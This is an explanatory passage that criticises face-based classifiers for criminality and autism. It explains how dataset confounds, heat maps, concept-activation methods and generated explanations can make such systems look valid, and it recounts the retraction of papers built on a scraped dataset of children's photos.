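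Hashemi and Hall cropped all the pictures, made them the same size and turned them grey, which removed the differences a person would notice first. Bowyer and colleagues list several that remained. The mug shots were printed photographs digitized with one model of camera, while the other pictures were taken directly from live people with various cameras. The mug shots were PNG files, which preserve every pixel, and the rest were JPG files, which discard some detail. The mug shots were originally grey, while the others had been converted from color. Each of these differences matched the labels perfectly, so the network could have scored 97% without using anything about a face.

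Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the two groups of pictures came from different sources, and they warned against generalizing from their result. They thought the disparities might have helped the classifier slightly. They properly tested one confound, sex. Women made up 4% of the criminal pictures and 25% of the others, so they trained the classifier again on men alone and got similar accuracy. This test did not address the differences in cameras and file formats.

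The mug shots also record only arrests. Bowyer and colleagues searched the collection's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them.

Hashemi and Hall withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* (2020) because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. Flaws in the data were not the reason, so somebody who read only the notice could reasonably suppose that the 97% figure was sound.

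Bowyer and colleagues built a classifier to show how easily one can reach such a figure. They took 1,721 NIST mug shots and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection, and counted the directions in which light turns to dark across small patches of each picture. A simple support vector machine trained on 60% of these pictures sorted the rest with 95.86% accuracy. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third collection, FERET, whose subjects were very unlikely to be convicts. It labelled 63% of them criminal, presumably because posed portraits look more like mug shots than casual pictures do.

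This shows that one should expect an accuracy in the high nineties from this design even if faces carry no information about crime. It doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network worked the same way, because the program and the non-criminal pictures were different. The second step also takes little work, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that none of the papers claiming to detect criminality had included it.

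Computer vision researchers have known about the underlying problem for years. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that simple classifiers could tell which research collection a picture came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the test with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern network identified the right collection for 84.7% of unseen pictures, compared with the third it would get by guessing. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes an experiment in which Model and Shamir cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each picture in several collections. Software could still classify the pictures from these patches, which contained no part of the object. In one popular collection used for research on recognizing relatives from their faces, each parent and child were cropped from the same photograph.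 A program that compared only the colors of the two crops beat several published methods.

### Could better data rescue the idea?

Bowyer and colleagues do not think criminality can be read from a face. They imagine a person photographed at five points in life: before ever thinking of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to label each picture as criminal or non-criminal. Labeling all five criminal assumes that criminals are born that way and look like criminals. Applying the label only from the decision, the crime or the conviction onward assumes that this event changes the face. Laws also vary, so a marijuana user might become a non-criminal by crossing a state line, even though their face stays the same.

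The argument works against any system that claims to recognize criminality itself, but a defender might well object that it doesn't rule out every correlation. Prison may leave marks on a face, as Pasquale suggested, and so may hard living before prison. A weak statistical link like this doesn't require the face to change at the moment of the crime. Similarly, Goring's convicts were shorter than other men, though committing a crime had not changed their height.

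For researchers who remain unconvinced, Bowyer and colleagues describe what better evidence would look like. One design compares pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record. Another does the same with two similar-looking people from one group photograph, such as a sports team's. Someone other than the developers should hold the test pictures, so that the developers can't keep adjusting their software until it passes. Bowyer and colleagues also propose that journals reject any paper in which the pictures for each label come entirely from a different source. This rule would have stopped both studies, but a paper could satisfy it and still use labels that reflect a court's prejudices.

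Studies of human guessers suggest that little accuracy remains once the photographs are comparable. Valla, Ceci and Williams found that people could tell criminals from non-criminals in some cases, but they used mug shots for the first group and campus photographs of students for the second. When a later Cornell study took all its photographs from one source, accuracy was low, though still above chance. Todorov reports a similar drop for wealth. People guessed a stranger's social class correctly about 57% of the time from dating-site pictures and 51.5% from standardized ones, where chance is 50%.

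### Eleven wrong flags for every right one

Suppose a classifier really did recognize 90% of offenders and clear 90% of everyone else. The police run it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) are offenders. It flags 90 of the offenders, but it also flags 10% of the 9,900 others, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 people flagged, about 92% are not offenders.

With the same error rates, the classifier would have looked far better on Wu and Zhang's collection, where 39% of the men had the criminal label. It would flag 657 of the men with that label and about 113 of the others, so 85% of its flags would be right. The improvement comes entirely from the different mix of people. For even half of its flags among the 10,000 to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of innocent people instead of 10%.

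If the vendor attached a heat map or a written reason to every flag, 90 flags would still be right and 990 wrong. "Curved upper lip" could accurately explain why the classifier produced each of the 990 wrong flags. An officer could improve the ratio only by discarding a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones, and that takes evidence about what the people did.

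## How a heat map over a face is made, and why it looks like a finding

Wu and Zhang marked parts of the face in red, using a statistical procedure for choosing features. Researchers who train neural networks now usually make such patches with a ready-made explanation method, which they can run on almost any classifier and any picture. Three common methods are the gradient map, Grad-CAM and LIME.

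### Three methods

The gradient map is the simplest. Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2013. It measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Here Mᵢ is the heat at pixel i, xᵢ is that pixel's brightness, and S is the classifier's score for the label. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel brightens and all the others stay the same. The vertical bars drop the sign, so brightening that lowers the score counts as much as brightening that raises it.

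Gradient maps tend to look like speckle. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives smoother pictures because it uses the network's intermediate results. On the way to a score, the kind of network these researchers use turns a photograph into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern, perhaps the corner of a mouth, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight and adds the weighted maps together:

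αₖ = (1/n) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

M(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

Here k is the number of a feature map, p is one cell of its grid, and n is the number of cells. Aₖ(p) is the strength of pattern k in cell p, and S is again the score. Σₚ means adding over all cells, so αₖ is the average gradient, which measures how much the score tends to rise when pattern k gets stronger. Σₖ adds up the weighted feature maps, and max(0, …) replaces any negative total with zero, which hides the cells that count against the label. M(p) is the heat in cell p. Finally, the software stretches the small grid over the whole photograph.

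LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the network. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published it in 2016. The software divides the picture into m patches, makes many copies with some patches switched off, for example by painting them gray, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that estimates the score from the patches left on:

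g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

It chooses the numbers w₀ to wₘ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

The letter z records which patches are on in one copy of the picture, so z₁ is 1 if the first patch is on and 0 if it is off, and so on up to zₘ. The classifier's real score for that copy is f(z), and g(z) is the formula's estimate. The number w₀ is the estimate with every patch off, and each of the other w's is the amount one patch adds. The factor π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and Σ adds over all the copies. LIME also limits how many patches the formula may use, to keep it readable. The software then colors the patches with the largest w's.

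### One smile, any label

Suppose a developer divides each picture from the invented dishonesty example into four patches covering the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth. Nine in ten people smile in folder A, the staff portraits, and one in ten smiles in folder B, the booking photographs. The classifier now scores how likely a picture is to come from folder A, still using only the smile. Its score is S = 0.1 + 0.8s, where s runs from 0 for no smile to 1 for a full one.

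For a portrait with a full smile, the gradient is 0.8 at the mouth and zero everywhere else. For Grad-CAM, suppose the network has one feature map, which detects smiles. Its value is 1 in the mouth cell and 0 in the others, and s is the sum of its cells. The gradient is then 0.8 in every cell, so the map's weight is 0.8 and the heat is again 0.8 at the mouth and zero elsewhere. LIME can make sixteen different copies of the portrait. The eight with a visible mouth score 0.9 and the eight without one score 0.1, so the best formula has w₀ = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 for the mouth and weights of zero for the other parts.

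All three results are faithful, and none of the arithmetic involves the meaning of the label. If the developer calls folder A "honest", the heat map highlights the mouth for honesty. Every number stays the same if the developer renames the folder "liberal", "trustworthy" or "not autistic" and retrains the classifier in the same way.

The methods agree less if the developer asks for folder B's score, which is 1 − S. On the same smiling portrait, the gradient map still highlights the mouth, because it ignores the sign. LIME gives the mouth a weight of −0.8. Grad-CAM produces a blank map, because the only evidence counts against the label and the formula sets such evidence to zero. Each result is correct by its own definition, but a reader who saw only one of them could form quite a different idea of the same simple classifier.

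### Why maps of faces are easy to misread

If researchers crop their photographs to the face, as Wu and Zhang did, a heat map can only highlight what remains in the picture. A classifier might rely on the file format or the grain of one camera, as Hashemi and Hall's might have done. Those traces run through the whole image, so the map would still highlight the eyes, cheeks or chin, and the result would look like a discovery about those features. If the picture were uncropped, the map might highlight a wall, which could make someone suspicious.

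The colors also make weak effects look strong. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes how the software scales Grad-CAM's small grid by its highest value before enlarging it. The hottest cell therefore always gets the strongest color. In the four-patch example, the mouth would be just as red if a smile moved the score by 0.008 instead of 0.8.

Grad-CAM's grid is often only seven cells by seven. On a face 14 centimetres wide that fills the frame, each cell is two centimetres across. Stretching the grid to the size of the photo blends the cells into soft-edged blobs, which can seem to follow the cheekbone or the lip even though the method cannot pick out details that small.

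Authors can print only a few maps, and they prefer clear ones from faces that the classifier got right. One person in ten in folder B smiles, so the classifier wrongly assigns that person to folder A. The map for this mistake is identical to the map for a correct answer. A printed row of correctly classified faces with red mouths can't show how often the classifier is wrong or whether the maps for its mistakes look different.

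Even an ideal heat map only marks a location. If it colors the mouth red, the relevant feature could be a smile, the shape of the lips, lipstick, a missing tooth or the blur of a child who moved. Wu and Zhang and their critics could argue about measurements of the lip, which a heat map doesn't provide.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular saliency maps barely depended on the classifier they were supposed to explain. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describes two randomisation tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained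 on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of heat map by scrambling the network's upper layers, which should change any map that depends on what the network has learned. The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two variants that draw crisp outlines, hardly changed. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The strongest outlines on a face are usually those of the eyes, nostrils and lips, so a map of this kind would look meaningful for almost any classifier.

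Passing these tests shows that a map responds to what the network has learned, but the map may still describe it incorrectly. The tests also don't show what the label measures. Shuffling labels changes which photograph gets which label, so a good map should respond, but renaming folder A moves no photographs and should leave the map exactly the same.

Zhang and Günther found a problem with Grad-CAM that the randomisation tests were not designed to catch. Stretching the grid over the photograph makes sense only if each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. To check this, they picked a cell, altered the photograph step by step to push the network's activity in that cell toward zero, and mapped the pixels that had changed. In a shallower face recognition network, the changes stayed mostly in the area under the cell. In two deeper networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face,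 so red on the forehead of a heat map could come from pixels around the nose.

One paper concludes that Grad-CAM and related methods are unreliable for deep networks. The warning is probably right, but the face networks the paper examined were built to recognize individuals rather than traits, and its evidence on this point consists of example images. The paper also promotes its own alternative, and it acknowledges that researchers have no universally accepted measure of whether a visual explanation is good.

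LIME avoids the stretching problem, but the way it hides parts of a picture can affect the result. Zhang and Günther point out that covering part of a picture with black squares or noise creates sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. Blurring may remove too little, because modern networks work well on blurred images. The four-patch example counted a gray mouth as an unsmiling one, but a real network was probably never trained on a face with a gray rectangle for a mouth, so the rectangle itself may cause part of the change in its score.

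### Children's faces from autism websites

These weaknesses matter more when the labels are also bad, as in a long series of papers on detecting autism from photographs of children. Many of them used a dataset that a retired engineer named Gerald Piosenka built in 2019, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. He downloaded pictures of children from websites about autism and uploaded them to Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people share data for machine learning. The set has more than 2,900 photographs, half of them labeled autistic. The other half came from across the internet, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026).

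Autism is a varied developmental condition that clinicians diagnose by assessing behavior. Nobody assessed the children for the dataset, and the labels were based on the type of website each picture came from. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that without identifying each child, there is no way to confirm whether any of them is autistic.

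Bishop also noticed that the children's poses, expressions and lighting varied a great deal, and described this as noise that would make any real facial difference harder to detect. She is right if the variation is the same in both halves. But a charity's website and a stock-photo page may well choose different kinds of pictures, which would make pose and lighting confounds that make the two halves easier to tell apart. The high accuracies researchers later reported fit confounding better than noise, though they don't prove it.

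Some researchers added heat maps. In an Indonesian thesis, *Explainable Deep Learning untuk Deteksi Gangguan Spektrum Autisme pada Citra Wajah Anak*, Windiyana (2025) trained a network on 2,940 of the Kaggle images and explained it with Grad-CAM. The network had an accuracy of 89% and an AUC of 0.95, and the thesis presents the method as a response to the need for detection that is "both reliable and clinically interpretable". In *Autism Spectrum Disorder Identification from Facial Images*, Hossain, Al-Islam and colleagues reported 90.33% accuracy and used both LIME and Grad-CAM to highlight facial regions they called "crucial".

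*DeepASD* (2023), a conference paper whose abstract does not name its dataset, makes the boldest use of a heat map. It describes current diagnoses of autism spectrum disorder (ASD) as subjective and the criteria for diagnosing it from faces as unclear, and proposes using Grad-CAM "to suggest ASD diagnostic criteria based on facial morphology features". The best model had an AUC of 0.89, and the paper calls the result an "objective and easy-to-understand" way to diagnose autism early.

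Here the map is used as a source of medical criteria rather than as an account of the model. It could serve that purpose only if the labels recorded autism and the highlighted region contained something about the shape of the face, rather than an expression or a shadow. An AUC of 0.89 is no evidence for either. It is also unclear how a doctor would use the criteria, since a warm-colored patch around the eyes on a heat map is not a sign anyone can look for in a child.

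In July 2025 *Scientific Reports*, a large general science journal, published *Automated identification of autism spectrum disorder from facial images using explainable deep learning models* (Atlam, Aljuhani and colleagues, 2025). The full title of *Efficient deep learning-based data-centric approach for autism spectrum disorder diagnosis* (Alam, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) also describes a diagnosis from facial images "using explainable AI". LIME and Grad-CAM explain the software's score, but readers can easily take such titles to mean that the software can explain the diagnosis.

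These additions have a sensible motive. In *Early autism detection*, Agrawal and Agrawal (2025) review systems that use behavior, brain scans, genes or eye movements rather than face photographs, and argue that opaque models are a liability in a clinic because doctors need to interpret the reasoning behind a diagnosis. They are right about what doctors need, but they also write that explanation methods such as LIME help researchers "find the exact linkages". LIME finds only links between patches of the input and the model's output.

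Other papers in this literature were more explicit about why a face should reveal autism. Alam, Rashid and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis Using Facial Images*, which used the Kaggle set, wrote that "facial characteristics reflect the psychological qualities of the human brain", a claim Lavater would have accepted. Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini (2022), in *Identification of Autism in Children Using Static Facial Features*, investigated whether features in children's photographs could serve as a "biomarker", a measurable bodily sign of a condition. Both papers have since been retracted.

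### What happened with other children

A classifier that had learned the facial signs of autism should also work on children outside the Kaggle set. Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, trained two networks on Kaggle pictures alone and tested them on 19 children from their research program in Tabriz, Iran. One network classified 8 of the children correctly and the other classified 13 correctly, while labeling every child non-autistic would have given 10 correct answers.

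Nineteen children are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is well below the roughly 90% that researchers report within the Kaggle set. When Mohammadi and colleagues trained the networks further on other local children, the scores rose to 13 and 17 out of 19. But they filmed the autistic children in an autism clinic and the others in a kindergarten, so the networks may have learned to tell the rooms apart by their light. Boys also made up 81% of the autistic group and 55% of the other. A program that called every boy autistic and every girl non-autistic would correctly classify 57 of the 92 children in the full local sample, or 62%. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that their networks can diagnose autism.

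Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that whether autistic children's faces differ on average is a valid line of research. The face and the brain develop at around the same time in the womb, so a difference in one might accompany a difference in the other. Testing this requires a large, tightly controlled set of images, collected with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. But Alvares and Bishop both say that facial features cannot be used for diagnosis.

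At least one team saw the problem with the labels early. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, called the Kaggle set "low-quality, and low-fidelity", collected pictures of clinically diagnosed children instead, and reported 95% accuracy. Confirmed diagnoses fix the labels, but that accuracy is evidence about faces only if the same people photographed both groups in the same way.

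### The retractions

The warning had little effect. *Brain Sciences* published it in October 2021, then published Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini's biomarker paper less than three months later. Kaggle removed the dataset in 2022 for violating its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive and other users uploaded copies. When a Kaggle user raised concerns about consent, Piosenka replied that the pictures were public and asked what could be more ethical than trying to detect autism early.

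The publisher Springer Nature came across the dataset in the autumn of 2025 through two papers under separate investigation. One had come to its attention because a computer scientist, Guillaume Cabanac, noticed "tortured phrases" in it, odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. The company then searched its catalogue and found 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that used a version of the dataset. When The Transmitter broke the story, Springer Nature had retracted five and planned to retract the other 33. It said it was doing so because the dataset was unreliable and nobody had obtained ethical approval or consent for the images.

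Springer Nature also decided to remove all but one of the 38 papers, leaving only the retraction note and basic details such as the title and authors. That protects the children, but nobody can now study the maps in those papers. *Scientific Reports* belongs to Springer Nature, but the news reports do not list the 38 titles, so it is unclear from them whether work by Atlam and colleagues is among them.

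Medical Brief reported that nearly all of these retractions were complete by March 2026. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had attached expressions of concern, which warn readers without withdrawing a paper, to 25 articles. Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley had also retracted articles, although Wiley told The Transmitter that its two retractions in 2023 were part of an unrelated investigation. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning.

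More retractions followed that year. *Frontiers in Psychology* retracted a paper in May. In August, *Bioengineering* (2026) retracted the 2022 study by Alam and colleagues, and *Healthcare Technology Letters* (2026) retracted a comparison of networks for detecting autism from faces. *Brain Sciences* retracted two papers in October, one by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini and a 2021 paper by Akter, Ali and colleagues.

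Many of the researchers objected. In a *PLOS One* retraction notice (2025) for a paper on recognizing autistic children's emotions, the authors replied that they had used Kaggle data in good faith and followed what they took to be standard practice in computer science. They were probably right about the practice. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications citing a version of the autism dataset, and computer scientists routinely compare methods on shared data they did not collect. What the labels mean hardly matters for such comparisons, as long as everyone uses the same ones, but it matters a great deal when a paper offers the result as a way to diagnose children.

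The retraction notices concern the diagnoses and the missing consent, and do not discuss heat maps. Unreliable diagnoses were reason enough to withdraw the papers, so the editors did not need to address the maps. But a researcher could read every notice and still believe that a red patch around the eyes would have been evidence about autism if the diagnoses had been verified.

In June 2026, six weeks after retracting the *Frontiers in Psychology* paper, Frontiers published *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*. In it, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported 96.2% accuracy on 2,936 pictures from a public autism face set on Kaggle and described facial patterns as a "non-invasive surrogate biomarker". They acknowledged that the set gives no ages, ethnicities or camera details, and left testing on other data for later. Frontiers had retracted the earlier paper because its images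 had no documented clinical histories or confirmed diagnoses behind them, according to the retraction notice (2026).

Retracted studies also remain cited in reviews. Mohammadi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis* that studies of faces show "distinctive features" in autistic children. In October 2026 the journal reported in a *Notification* (2026) that several articles cited in the review's section on faces had since been retracted, and added that this did not compromise the review's overall conclusions.

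## How named concepts and written reasons turn patterns into character descriptions

Readers of a heat map have to put the colored patch into words themselves. Concept explanations supply a phrase, such as "heavy brow", and some systems write out a reason in full sentences. These phrases and sentences read much more like a description of a person than a red patch does, so it matters where the words come from.

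### Finding a direction for "heavy brow"

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known concept method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They wanted explanations that covered a whole class of pictures instead of one picture at a time. They also wanted users with little technical knowledge to be able to ask about any concept they liked. The method has four steps:

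1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30 from a search engine, and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets. At one chosen layer, it turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called activations.
3. A simple classifier finds a boundary between the activations of the concept pictures and those of the random ones. The direction that crosses this boundary at a right angle, toward the concept pictures, is the concept activation vector, v.
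4. For each picture x in the class under study, the software works out whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

In symbols:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

TCAV score = share of the class's pictures for which S(x) > 0

Here h is the network's score for the class, and ∇h(x) lists how fast that score rises with each number in the layer. The dot product multiplies each rate by the matching entry in v and adds the results. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving toward the concept nearly always raises the class score, a score near 0 means that doing so nearly always lowers the class score, and 0.5 means there is no consistent effect.

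Suppose a developer has trained a network to recognize "threatening" faces, and the layer has only two numbers. One of them, b, rises with the shadow over the eyes, and the other, s, rises with a smile. The developer searches the web for "heavy brow" and mostly gets scowling men, who average b = 0.9 and s = 0.1. Random faces average b = 0.3 and s = 0.9. Subtracting the random averages from the heavy-brow averages gives v = (0.6, −0.8). (TCAV normally fits a classifier at this point, but subtracting averages is a common shortcut.)

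For one face with the label "threatening", the score rises at a rate of 0.2 with b and falls at a rate of 0.5 with s:

S = (0.6 × 0.2) + (−0.8 × −0.5) = 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52

The result is positive, so this face counts toward the TCAV score. If 90 of 100 threatening faces come out positive, the score is 0.9, and the developer can report that a heavy brow makes the network classify a face as threatening. But 0.40 of the 0.52 came from the missing smile. If a classifier ignored the brow, S would be 0.40 for every face, and "heavy brow" would get a perfect score of 1.

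Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard any concept whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. This helps rule out arbitrary collections, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of the scowls, because the same scowling men appear in every run. The method also allows a direct comparison between two concepts, so a developer who had thought of expression could solve the problem by comparing heavy brows with light ones on faces that have the same expression.

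### Who chooses the words

In this example, people supplied both names. The developer chose to test brows, picked the pictures and called the folder "heavy brow". Whoever labeled the training photographs decided which faces were threatening. As with heat maps, a new name such as "brutish brow" would change none of the numbers. Someone could also collect 30 pictures of handle-shaped ears, which Lombroso counted among the marks of the criminal, and get a TCAV score for those. A high score would mean that the classifier is sensitive to the direction in its activations associated with those pictures, but TCAV has no information about whether people with such ears threaten anybody.

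TCAV can describe a network well when the concept pictures are clean. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When they showed 50 people heat maps of the same networks, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

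TCAV's developers also applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and it often graded mild cases too high. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could say this because medicine had already established what the sign means. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a heavy brow means about a person's character, so an expert on faces who saw a TCAV score of 0.9 for it could check the score only against folklore.

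Abstract concepts are harder to define. Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives, then used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, which they suggested might relate to the suits and ties executives wear. They presented this as a way to reveal biases in the example pictures, and it is a good one. But a user who saw only "CEO: 0.9" in a report on a face would probably think the score described leadership rather than clothing.

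### How much depends on the example pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network using two collections of example pictures. They compared the directions that the two collections produced for 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.1, even though the classifiers behind the directions recognized their concepts quite well. When they used a simpler concept method, the explanation for the network's "hockey arena" category was grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, and playthings and roads with the other.

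A more recent experiment shows how a concept direction can perform well without capturing the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) first trained a standard classifier to detect a concept, such as horses, from a network's activations. They then collected pictures without horses that it had wrongly accepted, perhaps because they showed fields or fences, and trained a second classifier to treat those pictures as horses. Across 148 concepts, the standard classifiers were right 81% of the time. The second classifiers, trained without any examples of the concept, were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The directions from the two kinds of classifier had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

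An accurate "heavy brow" detector might mostly be detecting things that accompany heavy brows in the example pictures, such as age, sex, lighting or a scowl. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that users are prone to confirmation bias here. Somebody has to work out what a direction represents when an algorithm discovers it by itself, but people rarely ask whether the name fits when the user chose it in advance.

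Some of the instability is easier to fix. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a user may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just by choosing different random pictures. They proved that the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The score may still vary as N grows, because it counts only whether S is positive, and S can change sign between runs for pictures where it is close to zero. They recommend averaging over many runs. The developer with the scowling men should do this to get a stable score, but it would still measure the wrong thing.

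### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Another design, the concept bottleneck model, builds the named concepts into the classifier. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes an encoder that scores each concept in the picture and a second part that computes the label from those scores. A face reader built this way might score "heavy brow", "wide jaw" and "thin lips", then combine the scores into "threatening". This looks like a big improvement on TCAV, because the explanation is a step in the calculation. A user can correct a concept score by hand and see whether the label changes.

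A score can contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the invented company that trained on police booking photographs and staff portraits has annotators mark each face as heavy-browed or not, and its encoder gives heavy-browed men a score of 0.92 in booking photographs and 0.88 in staff portraits. Anyone reading the output would take both scores to mean "almost certainly a heavy brow". But with a cutoff at 0.90, the second part of the model can use the "heavy brow" score to tell the two sources apart perfectly among these men.

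Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates it with a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", then uses it to predict "male". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is hard to notice. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), one sign is that a model sometimes performs better than the true concept values would allow. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) concludes that users can't read a concept score affected by leakage as the probability that the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a score by hand also becomes unreliable. Changing 0.92 to 1 would remove the extra information along with the error.

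*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that "heavy brow" is assigned to faces at random, and then retrains the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should now do no better than chance, which is 10% on a standard set of pictures in ten categories. One existing design still showed strong leakage, meaning that it used information other than the concepts' meaning, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. This suggests that engineers can fix the problem, at least on ordinary pictures.

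A low leakage figure can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information each predicted concept carried about the label than the concept's true value did. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11. A fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. Developers also have a reason to allow such shortcuts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) observes that forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can make it substantially worse at its task.

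Suppose a developer built a concept bottleneck model that rated faces as threatening based only on their brows, jaws and lips. Its explanations would accurately describe how it reached each rating, but the link between "heavy brow" and "threatening" would still come from whoever had labeled the photographs.

### A contest for explaining job interviews

Written reasons go further, because a sentence can connect a feature to a trait and the trait to a decision. In 2017 ChaLearn, an organization that runs machine-learning contests, asked researchers to build systems that made both connections from short videos. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest and its results.

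The organizers cut 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds each, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared the clips two at a time. They chose which person seemed more "friendly", "authentic", "organized", "comfortable" or "imaginative", and which one they would rather invite to a job interview. A statistical model turned these choices into scores for five standard personality traits and for the interview. The agreeableness score, for example, came from choices about who seemed more "authentic (vs. self-interested)".

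Nobody gave the speakers a personality test or checked how they did at work. The organizers were open about this and called the traits "apparent" throughout. Their stated aim was a system that could explain why a biased human assessor had turned someone down, not one that rejected people because of their faces.

In the first stage, teams predicted the interview score. The winner reached 0.921 on the contest's accuracy measure, only slightly above the 0.882 reached by giving everyone the average score. When Escalante and colleagues turned the task into a choice between above and below average, the best system was right 77% of the time. That result may overstate the system's ability, because 84% of the test clips came from videos that also supplied training clips, so a system could benefit from having seen the same person before.

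In the second stage, teams had to explain each recommendation in text. Seventy-two participants had registered, but only two teams finished. The winning team from the first stage reduced each of its five trait predictions to high or low and fed them to a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no rules. The software turned the path through the tree into sentences. It recommended against interviewing one woman because of her "low apparent agreeableness and extraversion impressions", and added that her combination of traits probably "does not leave a genuine impression for job candidacy".

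The phrase "low apparent agreeableness" is based on the judgments of strangers who watched pairs of short clips and tended to find other people more authentic than the person described. The sentence keeps the word "apparent" but still reads like a psychologist's assessment. It also describes the tree, whereas the interview prediction that won the first stage came from a larger model that combined face, voice and background.

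The other team, from Delft University of Technology, used simpler models to trace each score to measurable features, such as facial movements and the number of words spoken. For each feature, the team reported the speaker's percentile and whether a higher value usually raised the score. It acknowledged having no formal proof that these features were valid predictors of personality or suitability for an interview. The team's reports were long and dull, but it probably described what the system had measured more honestly.

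A jury of experts in psychology, recruitment and computing rated a sample of the explanations from 0 to 5. For "soundness", they judged whether the explanations were rational and, in particular, "do they seem scientific", so the contest rewarded plausibility. They also rated whether the explanations helped them understand how the model worked, which is closer to faithfulness, but they judged this by reading the explanations and watching an optional video. The decision-tree team scored 4.31 for clarity against 3.33 for Delft. On soundness the two were almost equal, at 3.40 and 3.43, and the organizers declared a tie for first place.

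Escalante and colleagues did find bias in the contest when they labeled the speakers by sex, ethnicity and age and compared the groups. The chance of an above-average interview score was 56% for women and 50% for men. It was 54% for white speakers and 44% for African Americans. The workers also favored younger women and older men, and the winning system largely reproduced this pattern. None of this appears in the rejected woman's explanation, because the tree used only personality traits. If prejudice had lowered her scores, the effect would have appeared in the explanation as a fact about the impression she makes.

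### Language models choosing between faces

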